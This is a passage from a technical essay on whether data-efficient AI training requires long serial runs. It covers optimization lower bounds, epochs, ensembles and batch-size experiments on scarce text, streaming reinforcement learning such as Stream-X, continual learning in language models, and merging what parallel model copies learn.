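These lower bounds concern only the number of sequential steps. Each query returns exact information about the function, as if the batch were infinitely large, so the theorems do not imply that small batches use data more efficiently. In gradient noise theory, the bounds limit how far extra chips can reduce S_min, the minimum number of steps.

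It is also unclear how much the theorems constrain neural networks. They guarantee that some hard functions exist, and the proofs build those functions specifically to hide information until the right round. Nobody has shown that a language model's loss hides information in this way. With a trillion parameters, Balkanski and Singer's exact formula also gives no guarantee beyond about 700 rounds, while large pretraining runs take hundreds of thousands of steps.

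### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

Linear regression has a fixed set of directions, and training only determines how far to move along each one. A neural network builds its own features as it learns, so the curvature and the location of the remaining error change during the run. The single-index results include some feature learning, but only for one hidden direction and random inputs. None of these theorems covers a transformer trained on text with Adam or Muon.

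The theorems also cover only differences between algorithms on a fixed learning problem. A learner that needed as little data as a person might have a better optimizer, or it might have a better architecture, better training objectives or more useful prior knowledge. The last three would change the problem itself. In the regression example, concentrating the signal in fewer directions reduced both the data and the number of steps needed. With accelerated SGD, the savings came from the optimizer, and getting the full savings may require small batches and a longer run. Whether a sample-efficient AI would have to train serially therefore depends partly on what makes it efficient.

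## Training repeatedly on scarce data

A developer with plenty of chips but little text can train on the same text many times. Zhang and colleagues' law implies that one pass over a smaller dataset takes fewer steps, but one pass over little text produces a poor model. Learning more from each example requires extra computation. Some ways of using that computation lengthen the serial run, while others mostly add work that can run in parallel.

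| Method | Where the extra computation goes | Effect on serial steps |
|---|---|---|
| More epochs | More passes over the same data | More steps |
| Stronger regularization | Hardly any by itself | More steps, because more epochs become useful |
| Training on altered copies of the text | More work within each step | No change |
| Larger model | More work within each step | Often fewer steps |
| Ensemble | Several models that train side by side | About twice as many steps for each model |
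| Snapshots | One longer run that yields many models | More steps |
| Distillation | A new model that learns from the output of others | A second run after the first |

Regularization here means any technique that makes a model less likely to memorize quirks of its training examples. Xu and colleagues propose a form that adds computation to each step without adding steps. The model trains on two versions of each passage, the original and one with random tokens hidden, and the number of epochs stays the same. With 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss about as much as 30% more unique text would have.

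Artificial data is an alternative to repeating real text, but so far it has worked less well. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on real text. Repeating 100 million tokens of real text gave a lower loss for the same total computation.

### Regularization and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, but set no limit on computation. With standard settings, their models soon overfit. Too many epochs raised the loss on held-out text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

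The most important change was stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every step. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models always did better, and their losses followed the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A single model of unlimited size would therefore reach 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match that.

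They then trained ensembles, which are groups of separate models that combine their predictions. The members had the same design but different random starting parameters, and saw the data in different orders. As the number of 300-million-parameter members grew, the loss approached 3.34, which is lower than the limit for a single model of any size, possibly because text contains many clues to the next word and each model learns to use a different selection of them. Separate training seems to be essential, since when Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one system, its loss was only 0.02 lower than a single model's.

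Training each member for twice as many epochs, with half the weight decay, lowered the loss limit for 300-million-parameter members to 3.27. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of members of unlimited size was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach it. That figure depends on curves fitted to the endpoints of other curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

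Ensembles suit parallel hardware because the members don't need to communicate during training. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters did best with 8 epochs, so by the doubling rule each member would train for 16. That is roughly 12,800 steps at the batch size used, about 262,000 tokens. The standard recipe did best with 4 epochs for models of this size. It would take about 12,000 steps on 3.75 times as much data at the same batch size, so the ensemble saved data without making the serial run much longer. However, a developer with the larger dataset could probably have finished sooner by using larger batches.

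An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every input. Kim and colleagues therefore distilled an ensemble into a single new model, which they trained on a mixture of real text and text the ensemble had written. The new model had 300 million parameters, an eighth of the ensemble's total, and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of that size.

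Distillation was the longest serial part of the process. The new model could not start training until the ensemble had finished, and it then trained on 33.4 billion tokens, or about 128,000 steps at the same batch size. Larger batches might shorten this stage considerably, because nine-tenths of those tokens were synthetic and the model saw each of them at most about three times.

Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A smaller batch size raised its average score on three benchmarks from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeated epochs raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6%, slightly better than a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens. The largest gain came from the ensemble, whose members can be trained in parallel, but the smaller batches, which require more serial steps, helped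 nearly as much.

### How much data a larger model can save

The benefit of model size has a limit, which follows from the scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data.

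Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, increasing either one by 1% lowers the loss equally, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old value. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives this loss,

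D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an 8.5-fold saving. The saving would be tenfold if both exponents were 0.3 and sevenfold if both were 0.35. Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and estimates the saving at about tenfold.

This limit applies to models that use computation optimally, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues note that developers now often train models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. These models are small for their data, so the size term is larger and adding parameters could save more data. If the size term were three times the data term, the formula implies that adding parameters could cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. Frank's figures put the gap between models and people at a factor of at least 25,000, and the size term would have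 to be 16 times the data term to save that much. Increasing model size is therefore unlikely to close the gap, although it could save more than tenfold for models that are small for their data.

The formula might also overstate how much extra parameters help when data is scarce. It implies that going from, say, 400 million unique tokens to 100 million raises the loss equally for small and large models. But Xu and colleagues found that the loss rose more for larger models, so extra parameters helped less when there was less text to learn from.

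Under Zhang and colleagues' law, training a much larger model on 8.5 times less text would also cut the number of steps to about a third, although each step might take longer.

### Batch size and the best attainable loss

Min ran the most direct test so far of whether getting the most from scarce data requires a long serial run. The experiments used models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters and up to 3 billion unique tokens. At each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs, so that large-batch runs could make as many passes over the data as needed. The table gives the results for the largest model on 1 billion unique tokens. The step counts are calculated from the other columns.

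| Batch size (tokens) | Best number of epochs | Steps | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 131,000 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 262,000 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 524,000 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 1 million | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 2.1 million | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The lowest loss came from batches of 262,000 tokens, and reaching it took 20 times as many steps as the best run with the largest batches. The two smaller models also did best at this batch size. Min repeated the experiment with four of the six batch sizes on two other billion-token samples, and the losses varied far less between samples than between batch sizes.

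Longer training did not help with large batches. At 2.1 million tokens per batch, the held-out loss rose from 3.124 after 8 epochs to 3.198 after 12, while the training loss was lower than with batches of 262,000. The model was overfitting. Min suggests that the noisier gradients of smaller batches act as a regularizer that delays overfitting. Batches of 66,000 tokens also led to a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss, apparently because the additional steps helped the model memorize beyond a certain point.

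The exact optimal batch size is less certain. Min kept Adam's β2 at 0.95 for every batch size, and Marek and colleagues found that this puts very small batches at a disadvantage. But poor optimization would not explain why the smallest batches reached a lower training loss.

The best batch size was well below the 750,000 and 1.2 million tokens that two laws for one-pass training recommend for this much computation. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 300,000 tokens for a billion tokens of data and 1.2 million for 20 billion. The best batch size was therefore close to the critical size for the amount of unique data, not the much larger total processed.

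Min also found that repeating a billion tokens at the best batch size gave the same loss as one pass over 6 to 8 billion unique tokens at that batch size, or about 16 billion in batches of 4.2 million tokens. With the usual large batches, repeated training matched one pass over only about 8 billion unique tokens. Tuning the batch size therefore helped about as much as doubling the unique data.

One pass over 16 billion tokens in batches of 4.2 million takes about 3,800 steps, compared with 76,000 for the repeated run. In this setting, the most data-efficient training used one-sixteenth as much unique data but needed 20 times as many serial steps.

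Larger models needed fewer steps. The best run took about 427,000 steps at 153 million parameters, 122,000 at 474 million, and 76,000 at 1.5 billion, while the loss fell from 3.332 to 2.977. Chai and Xiong found the same trend on a billion unique tokens, where the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Their epoch counts are much lower than Min's, probably because they used one fixed recipe and did not retune the regularization. Better regularization makes models more data-efficient partly by letting them benefit from longer runs.

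The order of repetition also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repetitions over the whole run.

### Other ways to regularize large batches

If small batches help by regularizing, other kinds of regularization might replace them, as Geiping and colleagues found for image classifiers. Min changed the recipe to combine the documents' passages differently in every epoch, use the same table of parameters for input tokens and for predicting output tokens, and apply weight decay to that table as well.

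For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the changes lowered the best loss from 2.977 to 2.946 with batches of 262,000 tokens, and from 3.124 to 3.030 with batches of 2.1 million. The gap in loss between the two batch sizes shrank by over 40%. The best batch size for the two smaller models doubled.

The new recipe made the best possible run longer, at 32 epochs and 122,000 steps, but reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. With batches of 524,000 tokens, the largest model reached a loss of 2.979 in about 38,000 steps. The old recipe's best loss was almost the same but took twice as many steps.

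Most of the benefit of repetition also came early. The table shows results for the new recipe at the best batch size, with the learning rate and weight decay retuned for each run length.

| Epochs | Steps | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3.381 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 3.102 |
| 8 | 31,000 | 3.020 |
| 16 | 61,000 | 2.967 |
| 32 | 122,000 | 2.946 |

Training for eight epochs gave 83% of the improvement from repetition, and sixteen gave 95%. A developer short of time could stop a quarter of the way through the full run and lose relatively little of the improvement.

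Min also tried to get the benefits of small batches while training with large ones. Neither reducing the batch size during the run nor training separate branches and merging them helped, and adding artificial noise to the gradients made training unstable. The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which several copies of a model train separately for a number of steps before combining their changes. It did not consistently lower the loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short text, by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points over the best ordinary run with the same number of steps.

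### The trade-off between GPUs and time

Min mapped the lowest loss for each combination of GPU count and deadline, measuring time in steps, because a single compute budget is inadequate when the best run is long and can use only a limited number of GPUs. Scaling studies usually use such a budget, which counts a thousand GPUs for a day the same as one GPU for a thousand days.

Large batches did better only when training was short. After 3,800 steps with the original recipe, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a loss of 3.124 with batches of 2.1 million tokens and 3.397 with batches of 262,000. After about 15,000 steps, the smaller batches had reached 3.108, which the larger ones never matched. In Min's comparison of GPU counts, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss when the limit was 8,000 steps, but a small batch on 16 GPUs did better when the limit was 32,000. Eventually neither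 more time nor more GPUs improved the result, and using extra GPUs to enlarge the batch made it worse.

Extra GPUs can still shorten each step. In a simulation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using eight times as many GPUs, with one passage on each instead of eight, made training 2.7 times faster at the same batch size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, splitting the model across eight times as many GPUs made each step 3.75 times faster. Communication delays canceled out any further gain.

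Min used the measurements to estimate the best run for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion unique tokens. The result was 214 epochs in batches of 6.3 million tokens, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, this would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A 3.75-fold speedup would reduce that to about 6 years. Min presents the estimate as an illustration, because the dataset is more than 3,000 times as large as any in the experiments.

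Most of this length comes from the size of the dataset. Min fitted one formula for the number of epochs needed to come within 0.001 of the lowest loss and another for the best batch size. Together they imply

steps ≈ 90,000 × U^1.15 / N^0.56

where U is the number of unique tokens and N the number of parameters, both in billions. The number of steps grows slightly faster than the amount of unique data and falls as the model gets larger.

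| Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Batch size (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 million | 17 | 230,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 38 | 420,000 | 90,000 |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 214 | 6.3 million | 340 million |

For a dataset the size of a person's language input, the formulas give an estimate of 14,000 steps, which is ten times the estimate for a single efficient pass but only 4% of the 350,000 steps in Llama 1's training run. Kim and colleagues' runs on 200 million tokens would have taken close to 14,000 steps too. The 22.6-year run would result from learning almost everything possible from an enormous dataset, not from learning with little data.

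A method that kept improving for thousands of epochs would take much longer than these formulas predict. The experiments covered only AdamW and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Min thinks mixture-of-experts models are especially likely to behave differently.

### Snapshots instead of separate models

An ensemble normally requires a full training run for each member. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduced the total computation by taking many members from the same run. It trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, in cycles of two epochs. At the start of each cycle, a high learning rate pushes the model away from its current solution. The rate then falls, the model settles into a new solution, and the system saves a snapshot. Gwern's catapulting proposal also raises and lowers the learning rate repeatedly, but to find one better model.

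After eight cycles, each new snapshot also learns to match the predictions of the previous one. At the end, a short fit on held-out text determines how much weight each snapshot gets in the combined prediction.

The baseline was an ensemble of eight separate models, each trained for 32 epochs, or 256 epochs in total, which reached a loss of 3.048. The snapshot method matched this loss with about 56 epochs, a 4.6-fold reduction in training passes. But the eight models can train at the same time, so their serial run lasts only 32 epochs. Mandal and colleagues found that a single run was the best choice for budgets of up to about 120 epochs, so all 56 epochs of the snapshot method run in sequence. The snapshot method therefore needs fewer chips but takes longer, with around 12,000 serial steps instead of 6,000 at their batch sizes.

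The longest experiment used five parallel runs of 192 epochs each and reached a loss of 2.987. Mandal and colleagues calculate that their reference models would need 12.9 times as much data to match that loss, and about 10 times as much to match the ensemble of eight. Training each run for six times as many epochs therefore increased the data saving by less than a third.

Parallel training could not replace the first few passes over the data. With a total budget of four epochs, one model trained for all four reached a loss of 3.365. An ensemble of two models trained for two epochs each reached 3.501, and an ensemble of four trained for one epoch each reached 3.687. Larger budgets favored more models. One was best up to about 128 total epochs, two up to 256, and three up to 512. Each model apparently needs some serial training before adding others helps.

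### When a smaller dataset takes fewer steps

Repeating a small dataset can shorten training. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found several artificial tasks that networks learn faster from a small dataset than from a larger one. In one of these tasks, sparse parity, each input is a list of 20 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of the numbers at the same six positions in every list, and the network has to learn which six.

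The task has about a million possible inputs. A small network took more than 2,000 steps to learn it when every batch contained all of them, and 1,500 steps when every batch contained the same random sample of 16,384. Because each batch was also much smaller, the total computation fell about 100-fold.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the weights in the network's two layers grow. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but it learns slowly while the second layer's weights are small. A small sample contains stronger chance patterns than a large one, and these make the second layer's weights grow sooner. In support of this explanation, training first on a small sample with random answers also sped up later learning of the real task. Gradient noise cannot explain the difference, since both runs used full batches.

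Better starting weights, or separate learning rates for the two layers, reduced the small dataset's advantage and sometimes removed it. The speedup seems to come from correcting a poor setup, so a well-tuned run on more data could be just as fast. Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the effect directly in much ordinary text, which is less structured and already contains many near-duplicates. They think it is more likely in formal reasoning, and cite another group's finding that, for the same amount of computation, language models learned mathematics and coding better from more epochs on fewer examples.

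## Learning one experience at a time

Most of the methods discussed so far assume that the developer has the whole dataset before training starts and can shuffle it. A person or robot gets experience in the order it happens. If learning well from such a stream required an update after every event, a sample-efficient AI might have to train serially no matter how good its optimizer was.

### What changes when data arrives in order

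Successive examples in a stream resemble each other. Neighboring frames of a video are almost identical, so their gradients are too, and averaging them removes little noise. The rule that variance falls as 1/B holds only for independent examples. If the correlation between examples k steps apart is ρ^k, the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.98 the factor is 99, so 10,000 successive examples give about as good an average as 100 independent ones.

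An agent's actions also affect what it sees next. As a robot learns to walk, it falls less often and so gets fewer examples of falling. The data it collected earlier came from a way of moving that it no longer uses.

Training a network on a new task can also ruin its performance on earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Researchers noticed this in early neural networks, and according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, it is why they generally trained networks on a constant or randomly sampled mix of data instead of a sequence of tasks. Shuffling helps because each batch then mixes examples from different tasks. Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. A network could have either problem without the other.

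### One update of a streaming learner

In streaming reinforcement learning, an agent updates its parameters after each experience and then discards it. Early reinforcement learning algorithms worked this way, mostly on problems small enough to store in a table. As researchers moved to deep networks, they began to store experience and train on batches of it. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) attributes the change partly to the sample efficiency of reusing experience that is hard to collect and partly to the instability of streaming.

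Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, call this instability the stream barrier. In the current version of the paper, they cut the store of past experience to a single item in three standard algorithms, DQN, SAC and PPO. They tested DQN on 58 Atari games, and SAC and PPO on 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the typical result was close to that of an agent acting at random. Two classical streaming algorithms also failed when combined with deep networks.

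Their remedy, Stream-X, is a set of additions to the classical algorithms. One version, Stream-Q, trains a network to predict the value of each possible action, meaning the total future reward it will lead to. After each action it computes

error: δ = reward + γ × best predicted value in the next state − predicted value of the action taken

trace: z = γλ × old trace + gradient of that prediction

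increment: u = δ × z

The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. The trace is a fading sum of recent gradients, so the algorithm can use a surprise to correct the predictions that led up to it without storing any past experience. If γλ is 0.8, a gradient from ten steps ago counts for about 11% of its original size. The classical algorithm then adds α × u to the parameters, where α is the step size.

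Learning with a batch size of one is unstable because an unusual example isn't averaged with others. Observations, rewards and errors can vary in size by orders of magnitude, and a single large update can undo much of what the network learned earlier. Because successive experiences are so similar, the network's internal values can also drift as the stream of experience changes.

Stream-X first rescales each observation and reward using running statistics. It then normalizes the values inside each layer and starts the network with most connections set to zero, so that an update for one situation interferes less with others. Finally, it limits how far each parameter can move:

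v = max(β × old v, |u|)

new parameter = old parameter + α × u/v

Here v is a slowly fading record of the largest recent increment. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no parameter can move by more than α in one step. Suppose a parameter's increments have been around 0.01 for a long time, and then one of 10 arrives. The classical rule would move the parameter a thousand times as far as usual, while Stream-X moves it by at most α. RMSProp, an older optimizer that divides by a running average, could move it by up to about 32 times α at a common setting.

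This protection also slows learning after such a spike, because v is then 10 and ordinary increments move the parameter only a thousandth as far as before. At Elsayed and colleagues' setting of β = 0.99995, v takes about 14,000 steps to halve and 138,000 to return to 0.01.

When ingredients were removed one at a time, the effect depended on the task. A simulated four-legged robot's performance collapsed without the limit on updates, while removing most of the other ingredients made little difference in the racing game Enduro.

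### How much streaming methods learn from each experience

With these changes, Elsayed and colleagues found that streaming agents often did about as well as DQN, SAC and PPO with their normal stores of experience. This is good evidence that agents can learn without stored experience, but weaker evidence that they can do so with high data efficiency, because the Atari agents trained on 200 million frames, or more than a month of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that agents that learn a model of their environment tend to need less data than either the streaming agents or the ones they were compared with.

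Later work has improved the update itself. In Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, the agent decides how much a prediction should change and then works out the step size. An update of size α changes the prediction by about α × δ × |g|², where g is the prediction's gradient. To remove a fraction η of the error, the agent therefore uses

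α = η / |g|²

The step is shorter when the network is more sensitive. In tests without traces, the actual change in a prediction was nearly always within about 13% of the intended change.

On a simulated humanoid, this method reached an average score of 6,227, compared with 4,920 for the original 2024 version of Stream-X. It also depended less on reward scaling. Without scaling, its score fell to 5,534, while the older method's fell to 1,011. Sharifnassab and colleagues report that their method often performs on par with methods that replay experience, and a single SAC update took over 100 times as much computation as one of theirs. Better control of the step size can evidently recover much of the benefit of replay on these tasks.

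An agent can also get more from each experience by learning more than its reward. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud et al., 2026) describes ordinary streaming agents as "severely sample-inefficient" because they use each experience once and extract little from it. The paper adds a second task, in which the network predicts its own internal description of the next five game states. The table gives average scores on 26 Atari games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A score of 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

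| Streaming method | 40 million frames | With prediction task | 100 million frames | With prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream-Q | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The best agent with the prediction task scored higher after 40 million frames than any agent without it after 100 million. QRC(λ) exaggerates the gain, because it had barely learned to play these games without the task. Simply adding the task to Stream-Q lowered its score to 0.13, because the two objectives pushed the parameters in opposite directions. The improvement came only after Nilaksh and colleagues removed the part of the new update that conflicted with the old one.

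The prediction task needs a memory of five states, but memory alone does not explain the benefit. Giving streaming DQN a store of five experiences raised its score only from 0.12 to 0.13. The agents needed less data because they did more computation on each experience, which made each step slower.

### Why replay saves data

Experience replay also adds computation. The agent keeps its experiences in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, so each experience contributes to many updates. Random sampling breaks up the correlation between consecutive experiences, and the older experiences in the sample help prevent forgetting.

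Suppose two agents each act a million times. The streaming agent updates after every action, using only the latest experience. The replay agent also updates after every action, but on a batch of 256 stored experiences. Both take a million serial steps, but the replay agent processes 256 million examples and uses each experience about 256 times. The extra work is within each batch, so chips can do it in parallel. The replay agent could also update after every tenth action on batches of 2,560, which would process the same amount of data in a tenth of the steps. Whether it would learn as well depends on the critical batch size.

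Replay is the streaming counterpart of training for several epochs, and it lets an agent gather experience in order without having to learn from it in that order. Replay does not always help, and a small buffer can be nearly useless. When Elsayed and colleagues varied the buffer size for DQN, SAC and PPO, typical performance was poor with small and moderate buffers and recovered only with larger ones.

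Stored experience can also go out of date. In another of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps without warning. The streaming agent recovered after each switch, and its scores improved by roughly 850 to 1,000 points between its first and fifth visits to each kind of floor. SAC, with a buffer of a million stored experiences, learned the first floor well, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never recovered.

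Old data from the wrong floor probably contributed to the collapse but cannot fully explain it, since SAC kept failing after new experiences had filled the buffer. Smaller buffers helped only sometimes. Loss of plasticity is another possible cause. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether their agent did better because it avoided replay or because of its other components.

### Language models that learn during use

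Most language models in use today do not update their weights as they work, but they can still learn from their prompt. In this process, called in-context learning, a model reads a few examples or instructions and adapts its answers to them.

This matters a great deal for the serial training argument.

In-context learning is among the most data-efficient kinds of learning that AI systems do. A handful of examples can be enough for a new task, and the model learns from them without any training steps. A transformer can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, although it writes its answer one token at a time. In-context learning depends on pretraining with enormous amounts of text, so it does not make the whole system data-efficient. But it shows that a learner can use new examples efficiently without a parameter update for each one.

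What a model learns this way is lost once it leaves the prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of learning on sequences of tasks in which new subjects appeared, facts changed and agents accumulated experience. The best method depended on what had changed. Methods that improve the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, worked best for learning updated knowledge, though noisy rewards could misdirect it.

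Updating the weights in sequence brings back the problem of forgetting, because each update changes weights that earlier updates have already altered. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets out a simple test for this: train a model on 20 facts one at a time, and check after each whether it can still use all the earlier ones. The natural benchmark is the original model with the relevant fact in its prompt, because that model doesn't need to retain the fact in its weights. Researchers have several ways to reduce forgetting, such as protecting the weights that matter most for old skills or designing networks in which each update changes fewer connections.

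Agents that learn from one experience at a time can also use replay. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets language model agents keep learning after deployment. The agents meet each situation only once, as in the real world, where events can't be reset for another attempt. The system saves a record of each attempt in a buffer and trains on these records repeatedly in the background while the agent keeps working. This replay was critical for sample efficiency. On an adversarial task, the updated models transferred more of what they had learned to later situations, and forgot less, than models that relied on in-context learning.

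Compared with the game-playing agents, Fallah and colleagues' agents are more like a person learning a job. Their experience is sequential and unrepeatable, but the system doesn't have to learn from each event as it happens.

There is also a practical reason not to update constantly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the chip time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of weights, so an update can invalidate them. An operator who has to repeat these checks would prefer a few large updates to many small ones.

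### The case for constant updating

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the work on intentional updates, thinks AI should learn from its own experience throughout its life. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that the idea of a separate training phase is strange. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

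Their main argument is the big world hypothesis. In a 2023 talk at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Javed defined it as the claim that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Even with unlimited data, such an agent could not represent the best way to behave. It has to approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. A limited agent should therefore keep adapting instead of settling on one solution. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this argument with an agent that is limited whatever its capacity, because it is part of the world it is trying to predict.

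Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that people become useful at work by learning the details of their job, such as what their colleagues like. No training set could contain all these details in advance. Language models have to keep them in their prompts, whereas Sutton's approach stores them in the weights. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, describes a design in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns.

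Sutton regards forgetting as a form of bad generalization. Learning about one situation always affects behavior in others, and catastrophic forgetting happens when that effect is harmful. He thinks gradient descent solves the problems it is given, but nothing in it favors solutions that generalize well. He still calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and Javed are building on.

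If forgetting and the need for large amounts of data both come from poor generalization, a method that fixes one might help with the other. But the improvement would come from better generalization, and the same method might also work with large batches.

Patel replies that pretrained language models could be the foundation for learning from experience. They already adjust to surprises within a prompt, for example by abandoning a failed approach to a math problem, and their prior knowledge lets them succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Sutton answers that methods that start from human knowledge have repeatedly lost to those that learn from experience and computation alone. The researcher Andrej Karpathy is closer to Patel's view. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out*, he sees language models as ghosts distilled from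 human writing, not animals that grow up through experience, and considers improving them a legitimate path.

Robotics offers some support for combining the two approaches. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* describes walking on four legs and handling objects as hard and inefficient to learn from scratch through streaming, so its robots learned in parallel simulations first and used streaming only to adapt afterward.

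A more direct reply to Sutton and Javed is that an agent can keep learning without updating after every event. I find the big world hypothesis a persuasive reason for an agent to keep learning after deployment, but it isn't a reason to update that often. An agent could keep the day's events in its context, act on them immediately, and train on them overnight in large batches. This would fail only if its context could not hold what it needed in the meantime, or if the world changed too much between updates.

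### Whether updating in sequence saves data

To test whether sequential updating causes data efficiency, researchers would have to give two agents the same experience and the same computation per experience, and vary only how often they update. Comparisons of streaming with replay don't do this, because replay also changes how many times the agent uses each experience and in what order. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) comes closer. It compared batch sizes of 1 and 16 in a streaming task and found about the same average reward after equal amounts of training. This is a single demonstration on a small system, but it gives no sign of an advantage for smaller batches.

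On the present evidence, sequential updating accompanies human-like learning but isn't what makes it efficient. The improvements to streaming methods also support this, since they came from traces, better step sizes and extra prediction tasks, none of which obviously requires a batch size of one. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest that their way of choosing step sizes might help batch and replay methods too. Sequential updating may itself improve efficiency in a rapidly changing environment, where a delayed update leaves the agent acting on outdated knowledge, but the friction experiment does not isolate that effect.

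Gathering experience can still take a long time. Elsayed and colleagues also trained a physical four-legged robot to turn toward a fixed heading, using its camera and motion sensors. It was still off target after 6 hours and nearly accurate after 10. Faster chips could not have made the robot move faster. A second robot could have gathered experience at the same time, if the two could combine what they learned.

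## Merging what parallel copies learn

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posed the problem of combining parallel experience as a thought experiment. Suppose a developer makes ten copies of a model about as capable as an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a baking show, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developer combine everything the copies learned into one model that is at least as good as a model that did all ten activities in turn?

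The question came up in an online discussion of Byrnes's essay on the lifetime anchor, an estimate of the computation needed to train human-level AI, based on how much a brain does while growing up. The essay assumed the answer was no, which Byrnes called the worst case.

### The arguments of 2021

Gwern objected that AI systems already learn this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, trained in a few hours by having a great many copies play at an ordinary pace rather than one copy play extremely fast. Gwern also argued that harder and more varied mixtures of tasks have larger gradient noise scales, so an advanced AI could make good use of very large batches.

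A simple calculation supports the point about variety. Suppose that a model learns K unrelated activities, that their gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, and that each experience comes from one activity at random. Then

noise scale of the mixture = K × noise scale of one activity + K − 1

If one activity has a noise scale of 1,000, a mixture of ten such activities has a noise scale of about 10,000. Even if every experience gave a perfect gradient for its own activity, the mixture's noise scale would be 9, because experience of one activity, such as baking, gives no information about the others, such as trucks.

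Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured how the noise scale of reinforcement learning changes with difficulty on two simulated control tasks, counting each whole attempt as one example. Lengthening the attempts from 5 actions to 200 raised the noise scale from 13 to 533 for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot, the more complex task. But the noise rises partly because one reward at the end of an attempt must guide more actions. Some of the extra room for parallel attempts therefore comes from learning less from each one, and a more efficient learner might have less room to run them in parallel.

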